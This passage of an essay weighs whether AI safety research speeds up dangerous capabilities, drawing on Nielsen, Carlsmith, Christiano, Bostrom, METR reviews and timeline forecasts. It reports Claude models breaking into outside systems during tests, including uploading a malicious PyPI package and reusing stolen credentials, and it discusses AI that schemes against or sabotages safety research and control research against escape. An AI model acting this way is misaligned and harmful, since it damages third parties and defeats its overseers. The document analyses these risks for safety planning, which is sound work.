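Soares and Wentworth argue that we lack a way to align superintelligence. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that speeding up AI would be dangerous even if researchers found a way to align artificial superintelligence (ASI), because a system that understands nature well enough to find new medicines and materials will also come close to discoveries that people can use to cause enormous harm. Nielsen calls a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity, or kill most people, a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows whether such a technology is possible, but superintelligence could find in a few years what might otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never been found.

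An obedient system would not remove this danger, because somebody has to decide whom it obeys. Armies, intelligence agencies and people who object to restrictions on principle would want versions with fewer restrictions. Developers of those versions could reuse much of the work that went into the safer ones. They would also have a clear target in making a system understand the world, whereas people disagree about what it should refuse to do. Nielsen therefore expects unrestricted systems to be easier to build, and thinks alignment would be unstable unless one organisation dominated all others.

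Alignment work speeds up AI by making it acceptable to customers and governments, as Nielsen thinks RLHF did for ChatGPT. He calls such work "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for it anyway. They have much less reason to pay for defences against dangerous technologies or for institutions that could govern superintelligence. For comparison, the United States spent an estimated $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire.

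Nielsen is harsher than Soares, who called alignment research humanity's biggest hope. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he hopes he is wrong. He accepts that alignment may be necessary, but compares focusing on it to training only one's arms to become an Olympic swimmer. He advises people to work on governance, defensive technology or slowing AI down, and to ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society.

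Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that a single superintelligence may end up in control of the world, in which case its goals would matter more than anything else. Nielsen agreed that alignment matters in that scenario, but thought that companies would still do plenty of alignment work. He also thought that this work had probably brought superintelligence closer, while making it less likely that a single system would dominate.

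Nielsen's point about the market weakens his claim that individual alignment researchers do harm. If a company would readily hire somebody else to do the same work, the person who takes the job adds little to the danger. That is also a good reason to choose work that companies neglect. The harm he describes comes mainly from the field as a whole, or from researchers who develop a method well before anyone else would have. His argument also assumes that society would use the extra time to prepare. If governments and other institutions did nothing with an additional year, the world would be just as vulnerable when the dangerous technologies arrived a year later.

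## The case that early transformative AI makes the work urgent

People who mainly fear the first transformative systems accept a small speed-up because they expect those systems to resemble the models researchers can already test. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith says that if AI that can do most expert knowledge work arrives fairly soon, developers will probably have built it with training methods and architectures much like today's.

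The resemblance could also be reassuring. In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that current models were scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of their own. If they weren't, their near successors might not be either, in which case researchers would have less early danger to remove.

"Fairly soon" looks more plausible than it did then. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR (2026) thought it unlikely, but was uncertain, that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, could fully automate AI research. According to METR's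 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If fully automated research is a few years away, safety methods that take a decade to develop will be too late for the first systems that can fully automate research.

The remaining step is that a small speed-up does little harm. Carlsmith doubts that people working on safety should hold back much because their work might spill over into capabilities. Companies already spend so much on capabilities that one safety project adds very little to progress, and its benefits can easily outweigh the harm. Suppose early systems carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a project reduces that risk by 0.2 percentage points but brings the systems forward by a week. The project is worth doing as long as losing that week adds less than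 0.2 points to the risk.

### Shlegeris's reply to Wentworth

Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that most of the danger comes from later systems. Control research tries to stop early systems that deliberately work against their developers from succeeding. In a comment on the essay, Buck Shlegeris called it a reasonable account of control research's limitations, but he didn't think it showed that the research should get less than, say, 20% of all safety effort. He thought that preventing an early system from escaping, or from secretly sabotaging research on a huge scale, was good on almost any view of AI risk, and that the burden of proof was on people who wanted to ignore the problem.

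Shlegeris had not published a detailed estimate of how much this research matters. He said such an estimate would require forecasting, for example, whether escaped AI systems might force developers to build an uncontrollable superintelligence they would otherwise not have built. In that case an early failure would cause the later catastrophe, so the chance that an early system takes over by itself would understate the danger from early systems.

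Wentworth answered about eight months later. He had not replied sooner because he thought Shlegeris had accepted the limitations and just said that scheming seemed important anyway. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. "We haven't had that debate", Wentworth wrote, and he admitted that he had not argued strongly against Shlegeris's main point either.

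A hypothetical example shows how much that missing debate matters. Suppose the early stage carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the later stage 50%. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Halving the early risk would raise it to 47.5%, while halving the later risk would raise it to 67.5%. Work on the early stage would therefore have to be about nine times as easy to be equally worthwhile, unless it also made the later stage safer. Shlegeris considers his research tractable but did not quantify this.

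### Early AI as the researcher for later AI

Early work would make the later stage safer if early systems did the research on aligning superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks this research may take a huge amount of difficult work, and human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI accelerates capability research while safety still depends on human labour, people will probably run out of time unless developers hold back a great deal.

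He therefore proposes aiming first for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, since anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the weaker system. It may be much easier, and people might manage it even if they could never align a superintelligence unaided. Capability researchers already expect to need help from weaker AI to build superintelligence.

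On this plan, even someone who thinks early systems are unlikely to take over has a strong reason to care whether they are trustworthy. A scheming system could sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who wants the company to fail. A manager who is good at catching honest mistakes may miss ones the employee has deliberately hidden, and scientists have little experience reviewing such colleagues' work. He thinks the idea of getting safety research out of actively scheming AI systems "should scare us", and that developers in that position should first look for another plan, such as slowing down.

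In the example above, suppose that trustworthy early systems do research that cuts the later risk from 50% to 40%. If researchers have also halved the early risk, the chance of surviving both stages becomes 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. That is a gain of 12 percentage points, compared with 2.5 from halving the early risk alone.

However, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AIs doing alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments even if they had no hidden aims, because the research includes many vague tasks on which people struggle to supervise AI. Research that only prevents scheming would not address this problem, which is close to Wentworth's worry about slop.

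Carlsmith's answer is to begin with research that people can check well. He is fairly optimistic about automating safety experiments, because scientists have a good record of judging each other's experiments. Conceptual questions are harder, since often the only way to check an answer is to think about it, and people have a much worse record of agreeing that way. He suggests having AI run a vast number of experiments, including some on how far its conceptual work deserves trust. If this succeeded, experiments on early systems would help with the kind of theory that Soares thought needed decades of human effort. If people still couldn't tell good conceptual work from bad, the plan would stall at the part that Wentworth considers most important.

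### Would capability research gain just as much?

A reader of Wentworth's essay objected that developers would use trustworthy AI researchers to reach superintelligence sooner. Shlegeris answered that the objection counts against anything that gives developers more options while AI is speeding up AI research, "which isn't to say that it's wrong". The reader replied that it also counts against most plans for alignment that don't include a pause. Shlegeris said his research was never meant to be a complete plan.

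Another participant suggested that safety research would gain more from preventing sabotage, because a scheming AI would rather sabotage safety research than capability research. The reader wasn't convinced, because a later superintelligence might destroy the scheming AI as readily as it would destroy humanity, so the scheming AI could have reason to obstruct capability research too. Someone added that capability research may be harder to obstruct unnoticed because it has clearer measures of success. This seems a better reason to expect safety research to gain more, since it doesn't require guessing what a scheming AI would want.

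AI could help even if it sped up safety research and capabilities research equally. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers need ten years to learn how to align a superintelligence and five years to build one. Developers would have to wait five years for the safety research to finish. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the safety research takes one year and building the superintelligence takes six months, so developers have to wait only six months. Carlsmith doubts that the world will manage very long pauses, and he values automated safety research partly because it would reduce the restraint needed. But the reader's objection still holds if developers won't wait at all. Superintelligence would then still arrive before the safety research was finished, and it would arrive four and a half years sooner than without the speed-up.

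### Low risk because of limited ability

How much early danger there is to remove depends partly on how safe current models are. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low. The company's previous rating was "very low" (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version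 of the report.

Limited ability protects people only until the models improve. By then developers will need another reason to believe their systems are safe, and experiments on leading models are one of the few ways to find out whether they have one. But if models are safe mainly because they are weak, spillover also looks worse, because making models stronger sooner removes the main protection sooner. Jurkovic and colleagues' review is therefore a better argument for studying the strongest existing models than for building stronger ones.

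### Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests from the same outside supplier. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

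In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic later reran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

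Anthropic identified two faults: recklessness in pursuing a task, and "biased reasoning", or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It found no attempt to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task, so the incidents don't show the scheming that Shlegeris worries about most. Biased reasoning may be closer to Wentworth's concern. During training, Mythos 5 also showed milder forms of it, such as dismissing a failed test as unrelated or guessing what the answer key said. A system with those habits would be a poor judge of whether a superintelligence was safe.

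Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe. The company then built a simulated version of the test and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour and models acted harmfully only when they correctly believed that something about the situation was fake.

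The older Claude Opus 4.6 also acted harmfully, in 21% of runs. Researchers could have found this kind of behaviour without a frontier model, but they would have struggled to predict how much worse it would be in Mythos 5. This supports testing each leading model as it appears more than it supports the idea that safety research in general has to take place at the frontier.

The assessment also describes a safety method that seemed to make the product worse. Anthropic had prepared training tasks that the model could not complete legitimately, and it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point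 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released model averaged 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake and no longer believes they caused much laziness.

Nielsen argued that companies will supply alignment anyway because customers pay for it. In this case, a company with a strong interest in safety left some alignment out, partly because it expected customers to prefer the model without it. Experiments on a leading model showed the consequences of that choice, and the research had little obvious spillover into AI capabilities. The research may not help much with superintelligence. Anthropic thinks present training methods can probably correct these faults, but it describes making extremely powerful models robustly aligned as "an unsolved technical challenge".

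### Less time to prepare for the early systems

The weak point in the argument for urgency is that speeding up AI also makes the early systems arrive sooner. If they are the main danger, their arriving a week sooner gives everyone a week less to prepare, including researchers and officials who had nothing to do with the project.

Suppose early systems are two years away and would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe without further preparation, and that everyone's combined work is on course to reduce that to 10%. If progress is even, each week of work removes about 0.1 percentage points of risk. The project described earlier, which removes 0.2 points but shortens the time available by a week, is still worthwhile. But if the same preparation has to fit into one year, each week removes about 0.19 points, and the project barely reduces risk overall. Expecting dangerous systems soon makes useful work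 more urgent, but it can also make each lost week more harmful.

People who fear early systems may therefore want to slow AI down as well as study it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some reinforcement learning to improve safety after the year's incidents. By then, a number of researchers and company leaders thought the risk of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. Cotra argues that nobody can confidently put a limit on this risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become far more capable. That makes it hard to know how many weeks are left to prepare, or how valuable each one is.

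Carlsmith's point about the small effect of one project is also incomplete, because many small effects add up. A hundred projects that each brought early systems forward by three days would together bring them forward by about ten months. Christiano estimates a much smaller total effect, with safety research as a whole speeding up progress by less than 1%, or about a week over two years. In the two-year example, that would add 0.1 points of risk, so the research would be worth doing even if it achieved only a small part of the ten-point reduction.

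A few projects could be well above this low average. A project that brought AI forward by four to eight weeks, the minimum that Habryka's original figures imply for RLHF, would add 0.4 to 0.8 points of risk in the same example, so it would have to remove two to four times as much risk as the one-week project. The urgency argument is much stronger for work like the experiments on Mythos 5, which looked for a dangerous fault and tested a remedy, than for a training method that could help sell every model.

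## Whether time is worth more now or close to the danger

Losing a month years before the danger may do much less harm than losing one just before it. In 2010 safety researchers could have done little with an extra month, because the systems that worried them were nothing like the software they could test. Shortly before the first dangerous system is built, researchers could study something very similar to it, and officials would have a clearer reason to act.

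In a 2023 online exchange, Christiano used this difference to argue that speeding up AI costs less than it seems to. He supposed that making AI a year more impressive today would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year. Investment, chip production, training researchers and building products all take time, and better models speed them up only partly. Half of the lost year would therefore come back later, as slower progress. If a year close to the danger is twice as useful as a year now, the loss and the gain cancel out:

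−1 × 1 + ½ × 2 = 0

If only a quarter of the lost time came back, later time would have to be four times as useful to break even.

Christiano expected later time to be more useful because spending on safety and other preparation would grow as the danger became more obvious. He thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe, although he estimated a smaller difference on average. But he guessed that faster progress had gone from beneficial to harmful around the time of GPT-3. He said he might later decide that even in 2023 safety work had mattered too little for the lost time to do real harm.

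### Does lost time come back?

Christiano's claim that the half-year is returned depends on an overhang, a gap between what AI systems can do and what existing hardware, money and knowledge would allow. If researchers hold back a useful method, chips and budgets still keep growing, so progress may jump when somebody uses it. Christiano thought this was especially true of RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before answering. Both ideas are fairly obvious and quick to adopt, so leaving them undiscovered would slow progress only until somebody needed them.

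The critics he was answering replied that closing an overhang is the same as discovering new capabilities. A small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text-based game, knew about chain-of-thought prompting for a few years before it became widely known. Companies then trained their models to do it, and the models improved a lot. The critics counted the years before that as time gained. They also doubted that progress would have caught up by itself, because they thought AI research could have taken a different, safer path if GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn attention to scaling.

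Another participant described the case in which closing an overhang would clearly help. A hypothetical button immediately produces half of the remaining progress towards dangerous AI, then stops research for as long as that progress would have taken. The dangerous system arrives on the same date as before, and everyone has longer to study its predecessors. Real advances don't come with such a halt. They attract investment and give researchers better tools, which can bring the date forward.

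There is a little historical evidence on this. A researcher at AI Impacts, which studies technological trends, reported a preliminary check of past advances in AI and other technologies. Large advances did not seem to affect the rate of progress afterwards, so the lost time was not regained. The researcher warned that the dataset was small and the statistics were not rigorous.

If capability grows exponentially, a project that puts the field one month ahead brings every later milestone forward by only one month. The same is true whenever the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is, even if progress keeps getting faster. The project shortens the time before early transformative AI by a month, and the period between early transformative AI and superintelligence starts sooner but is just as long. The critics also argued that small advances compound, so a project that seems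 harmless now could have a large effect later, but this is wrong under these conditions.

### A peak between the two stages

People in this debate usually place the danger either in early transformative AI or in superintelligence far beyond it. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) measures the danger by the safety tax and places its peak between the two, when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent.

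He expects the tax to be low at first because AI that only matches people at research and strategic planning has few ways to destroy humanity. It would struggle to build its own power base, and running a leading AI laboratory in secret would take a huge amount of computing power. It could try to manipulate the company that built it, but the company would be watching for this and would have far more power.

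Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax will probably have fallen again by the time AI is strongly superintelligent. Moderately superintelligent systems will have worked out much of the theory of alignment, and people will have had a lot of practice applying it. Developers may know how to build minds that think safely without much supervision. Governments and companies will also understand the dangers better, so they should find it easier to agree on expensive precautions if they are still needed.

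In the middle period, AI may be far better than people at some kinds of research but not others. Capability research could then advance much faster than safety research, because its results are easier to measure and it may require less philosophical judgement. Safety research could instead benefit more, but Cotton-Barratt thinks the chance that capability research pulls ahead is enough to make the period dangerous.

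The fall after the peak depends on AI systems being good at safety theory. One reader gave only a 30–40% chance that a superintelligence trying to do what its developers wanted would be good enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophe, unless the developers made a special effort. Cotton-Barratt answered that his argument only requires AI to reason well about factual questions nobody can test yet, such as whether a new system would do something terrible, not to settle questions such as what is morally right. Developers could train the reasoning skill on simpler questions whose answers they already know. This only partly answers Wentworth's worry about convincing but wrong research, because a system could do well on the simpler questions and still fail on the important ones.

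Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident in this picture. He would not give up safety work on early systems, because their risks come first and nobody can deal with them afterwards, but he wants more political preparation for the period when making AI safe will take the most resources.

He had earlier tried to put a value on time near the peak, in a comment on Soares's argument about serial time. He considered the interval from when people understand the basic shape of advanced AI to when that AI reaches strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of it could be worth around 0.5–1% of the value of the future. If the interval is four years, one more month is about 3% of a doubling, worth 0.015–0.03% of the future's value. If it is one year, one more month is worth about four times as much.

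Cotton-Barratt thought keeping the systems in use close to what was technically possible might lengthen the interval. Someone asked why capability work by safety-minded people would do that, since it might bring both ends forward equally.

Wentworth objected that the interval was probably negative. Unless agent foundations made progress, he expected people to build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of. He imagined a genetic algorithm, which improves programs by random variation and selection, producing a superintelligence without anyone knowing how it worked. Doubling a negative interval would mean living even longer with a superintelligence that nobody understood. Another reader thought people already knew that the basic shape was very large transformers trained with something like RLHF. The two readers meant different things by understanding, since developers can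 know how to train a system long before anyone knows how it works.

### Bostrom's timing model

Economists and philosophers have also modelled how long to wait before launching a superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only alternative were never to build it, launching immediately would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%.

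Waiting can be better than either. Suppose the risk at launch starts at p and safety research reduces it by the same proportion each year. Let r be the continuous rate of that reduction, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch (2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a success (0.07%). The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. The formula gives these delays:

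| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is worthwhile for longest when safety progresses at an intermediate rate. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, waiting a year removes half a percentage point of risk. But 2.5% of people die in that year, and an immediate launch would have saved half of them, so waiting does more harm than good. At 90% a year, most of the risk disappears quickly, and there is soon little reason to keep waiting. At 10%, waiting remains worthwhile for more than nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%.

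Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. He splits the wait into the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is technically ready and any deliberate pause between then and full deployment. Before AGI is ready, researchers have to work on weaker systems, so he assumes moderate progress. Once it exists, they can examine the real system and use it to help with research. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, followed by about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the pre-AGI rate, and very slow progress after that.

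An example with invented numbers shows why this favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year before AGI is ready, but halves in the first year afterwards. If developers take five years to reach AGI and deploy it immediately, the risk is about 30%. If they take four years and pause for one, they deploy on the same date with a risk of about 16%. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

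The burst of progress is plausible but only assumed, and somebody has to be willing to pause. A leading company could pause for as long as its lead over competitors lasts, but Bostrom thinks any such lead is currently only a few months. If capability spillover from a safety project brings AGI forward by a month and the pause stays the same length, the world loses a month of moderate progress. If the spillover also helps competitors catch up, the leader may have to shorten its pause and lose a month of very rapid progress.

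Pausing has its own dangers. If companies stop building new models while chips and algorithms keep improving, the pause creates an overhang, and progress may be explosive when it ends. Systems just short of AGI might also make the world more dangerous, for instance by making biological weapons easier to produce. If so, the best pause would be shorter.

### Whose time counts

All these delays are calculated using only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom states this restriction, leaves future generations to later work, and says his models alone don't support any particular policy. If the aim were instead for humanity to survive, the drawback of waiting would be the chance that something else destroyed humanity first. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and ends with a successful launch. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years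 to about 38.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the restriction hard to excuse. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) calls it a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom present reckless advice as merely the result of one perspective. Bostrom's earlier work helped make the far future a central concern for people who study existential risk, and Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first.

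Häggström also objects that the model leaves out most of what people want. Many people care about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. In some cases, launching immediately is the best choice under the model even when the risk is 95%. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

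These criticisms weaken the case for hurrying more than the case for pausing. If researchers learn fastest once AGI exists, a month at that point is valuable to future generations too. But someone who gives future generations full weight has little reason to rush the earlier period, unless something else, such as competition between countries, limits the total time available.

### How late is late 2026?

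Whether a month lost now counts as early or late depends on how close the dangerous systems are. The finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before makes those systems look much closer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

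*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress requires researchers to speed up by much more than two times. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. Capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the speed of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times. If this continues to compound, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

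The evidence is weaker than these numbers suggest. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress; the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

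Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's baseline period includes the first of these models, so their arrival is unlikely to explain all of the later doubling.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than hire a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Most of their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between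 mid-2027 and mid-2028.

This was an abrupt change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would have sped up progress by November as much as they now believe it has. The group's forecasts have been too early before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

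Christiano's 2023 argument is much weaker if the transition is only a year or two away. Investment and chip production would have little time to fall behind and slow later progress enough to make up for a month lost now. Later months also couldn't be so much more useful than the present one, which would already be close to the danger. If only a quarter of the lost time returns and it is one and a half times as valuable, a project that loses a month recovers less than 40% of the loss.

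When research is faster, each advance also saves less time. If AI progress has doubled in speed, an improvement that would once have taken a month to find takes about two weeks, so a safety project that supplies it brings powerful AI forward by half as much as before. But safety researchers may get far more done in those two weeks. If they were working ten times as fast, losing two weeks would mean losing as much work as they did in five months before AI was helping. Their speedup is probably less than tenfold in theoretical work, where answers are harder to check.

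In Bostrom's model, the most valuable months would come once AGI exists, because that is when safety progress is fastest. Those months help only if developers delay deployment to use them. If competition makes developers deploy AGI as soon as it is ready, researchers will have only the months before it arrives to make it safe.

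## Calculating the tradeoff under both views

The dispute over whether lost time is recovered began with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture. Conjecture wanted "overwhelmingly convincing" arguments from anyone who advances capabilities in order to help safety. Christiano commented that the post would need numbers to be useful, and offered some for ordinary safety research, which speeds up AI only by accident.

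### Harm as a share of benefit

His estimate has three factors:

harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C

- A is the number of people working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. Christiano guessed 1–10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety work.
- B is how much these people speed up capabilities by accident, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
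- C is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, compared with the good done by a month of safety progress. He guessed 10.

Suppose A and B are both 10%. In a year, safety researchers bring AI forward by 1% of a year, or about 3.7 days. If C is 10, losing those days does as much harm as losing about 37 days of safety research. The researchers also produce a full year of safety progress, so the harm is 10% of the benefit. If A is 1% instead, the harm is 1% of the benefit.

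Christiano thought even this 1–10% range was too high. In that calculation, safety research is only a tenth of what reduces the danger, but capability research is all of what brings powerful AI closer. He put capability research at less than 30% of that, because better chips, experience with products and newly trained staff also matter. Multiplying by 0.3 lowers the range to 0.3–3%, and his own estimate was about 1%. He argued that avoiding 30% of safety topics to prevent such a small loss would reduce safety progress by well over 30%.

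He thought most of the disagreement was about B. Other people concerned about safety seemed to put B nearer 100%, and nearer 1,000% for good alignment work. The table shows the harm as a share of the benefit, using Christiano's range for A without his later correction.

| Accidental speed-up (B) | C = 10 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1–10% | 10–100% |
| 100% | 10–100% | 1–10 times the benefit |
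| 1,000% | 1–10 times the benefit | 10–100 times the benefit |

Christiano agreed that spillover would be worth thinking about if B were 100% and a major consideration in choosing projects if B were 1,000%. Only a small group could have a B of 1,000%. If a tenth of all AI researchers did, they would accidentally advance capabilities as much as the entire field could on purpose. A few people with an unusually useful idea could reach 1,000%, and RLHF may be an example.

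Where the risk lies mainly affects C. Losing a month means losing a month of everything that makes AI less dangerous, including theory, legislation and government preparation. Someone who fears early transformative AI will probably think experiments on current models are a large part of this, so C might be 10 or less. If someone fears superintelligence, they may think these experiments contribute a hundredth of it, which makes C 100. Even Christiano's low value for B then puts the harm at 10–100% of the benefit. He also expected C to rise as more of the world responded to AI, so the right figure for late 2026 is probably higher than the one he chose in 2023.

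The low end of his range is doubtful for another reason. He gets 1% by defining safety research narrowly, so that it employs 1% of AI researchers instead of 10%, but he leaves C at 10. A month of work by a tenth as many people is presumably worth about a tenth as much, while a lost month does the same harm as before, so C should rise to about 100. That brings the result back to 10%. Keeping C at 10 makes sense only if the smaller group produces nearly all the useful safety research.

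Christiano suspected that many people who call safety research harmful really believe that it doesn't make AI safer. If so, he argued, the real dispute is whether the work helps, and work that doesn't help would be a bad choice even without spillover. This is a fair point about how to argue, but the spillover still matters, because a useless project that brings dangerous AI closer harms everyone else as well as wasting the researcher's time.

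The estimate leaves out people who deliberately advance AI in the hope of making it safer. Christiano considered this deliberate acceleration a much bigger issue. In 2023 he thought OpenAI was probably bad for existential safety overall and Anthropic's expected effect was good, though Anthropic's plan gave him "significant unease". Conjecture replied that deliberate acceleration was its main concern too.

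### Estimates from 2026

Two more recent calculations put B at about 20%. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, considers a rule requiring AI companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of the computing power for capabilities would, which is a fifth of the 25% used for safety research.

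Under that rule, accidental progress would equal deliberate progress. If the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power, the spillover would make AI advance about 40% faster. A modest B can therefore matter a lot once safety research is much larger than capability research. But C would be much lower, because safety research would make up far more of what reduces the danger.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also uses 20%, in a model of a single company. At first the company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. As in Gan's model of rival companies, the transition from automated software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Taking computing power from customers to raise the safety share to 14.5% lowers the risk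 to 58.05% without spillover and to 58.68% with it.

The extra safety research therefore removes 17 points of risk, and spillover cancels 0.63 of them, or just under 4%. This is within Christiano's original range. By Gan's formula, the spillover brings the final system forward by about six days. Gan and the AI Futures Project agree on 20%, but this is weak evidence because Gan takes many of his assumptions from the project and neither measured spillover.

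The 4% also depends on safety research being productive and on its results still working for much stronger systems. Gan tries a version in which safety research is weak, half of the protection from early knowledge disappears by the end of the period, and there is spillover. These assumptions, which are close to the position of people who fear superintelligence, remove nearly all of the benefit. The same increase in safety research lowers the risk only from 98.64% to 98.06%.

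In Gan's model, a regulator who discovers that safety research has spillover should require more safety research. The regulator has promised to limit how much service customers lose, and spillover brings customers better models sooner, so more computing power can move into safety without exceeding that limit. Wrongly assuming no spillover can leave the risk of catastrophe up to 5.9 points higher than necessary. This result comes from the limit on lost service, so it doesn't show that spillover itself makes anyone safer.

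### Two stages of risk

A single figure for C conceals what happens at each stage. If p1 is the chance of catastrophe from early transformative AI, and p2 is the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence among people who survive the first stage, then

survival = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

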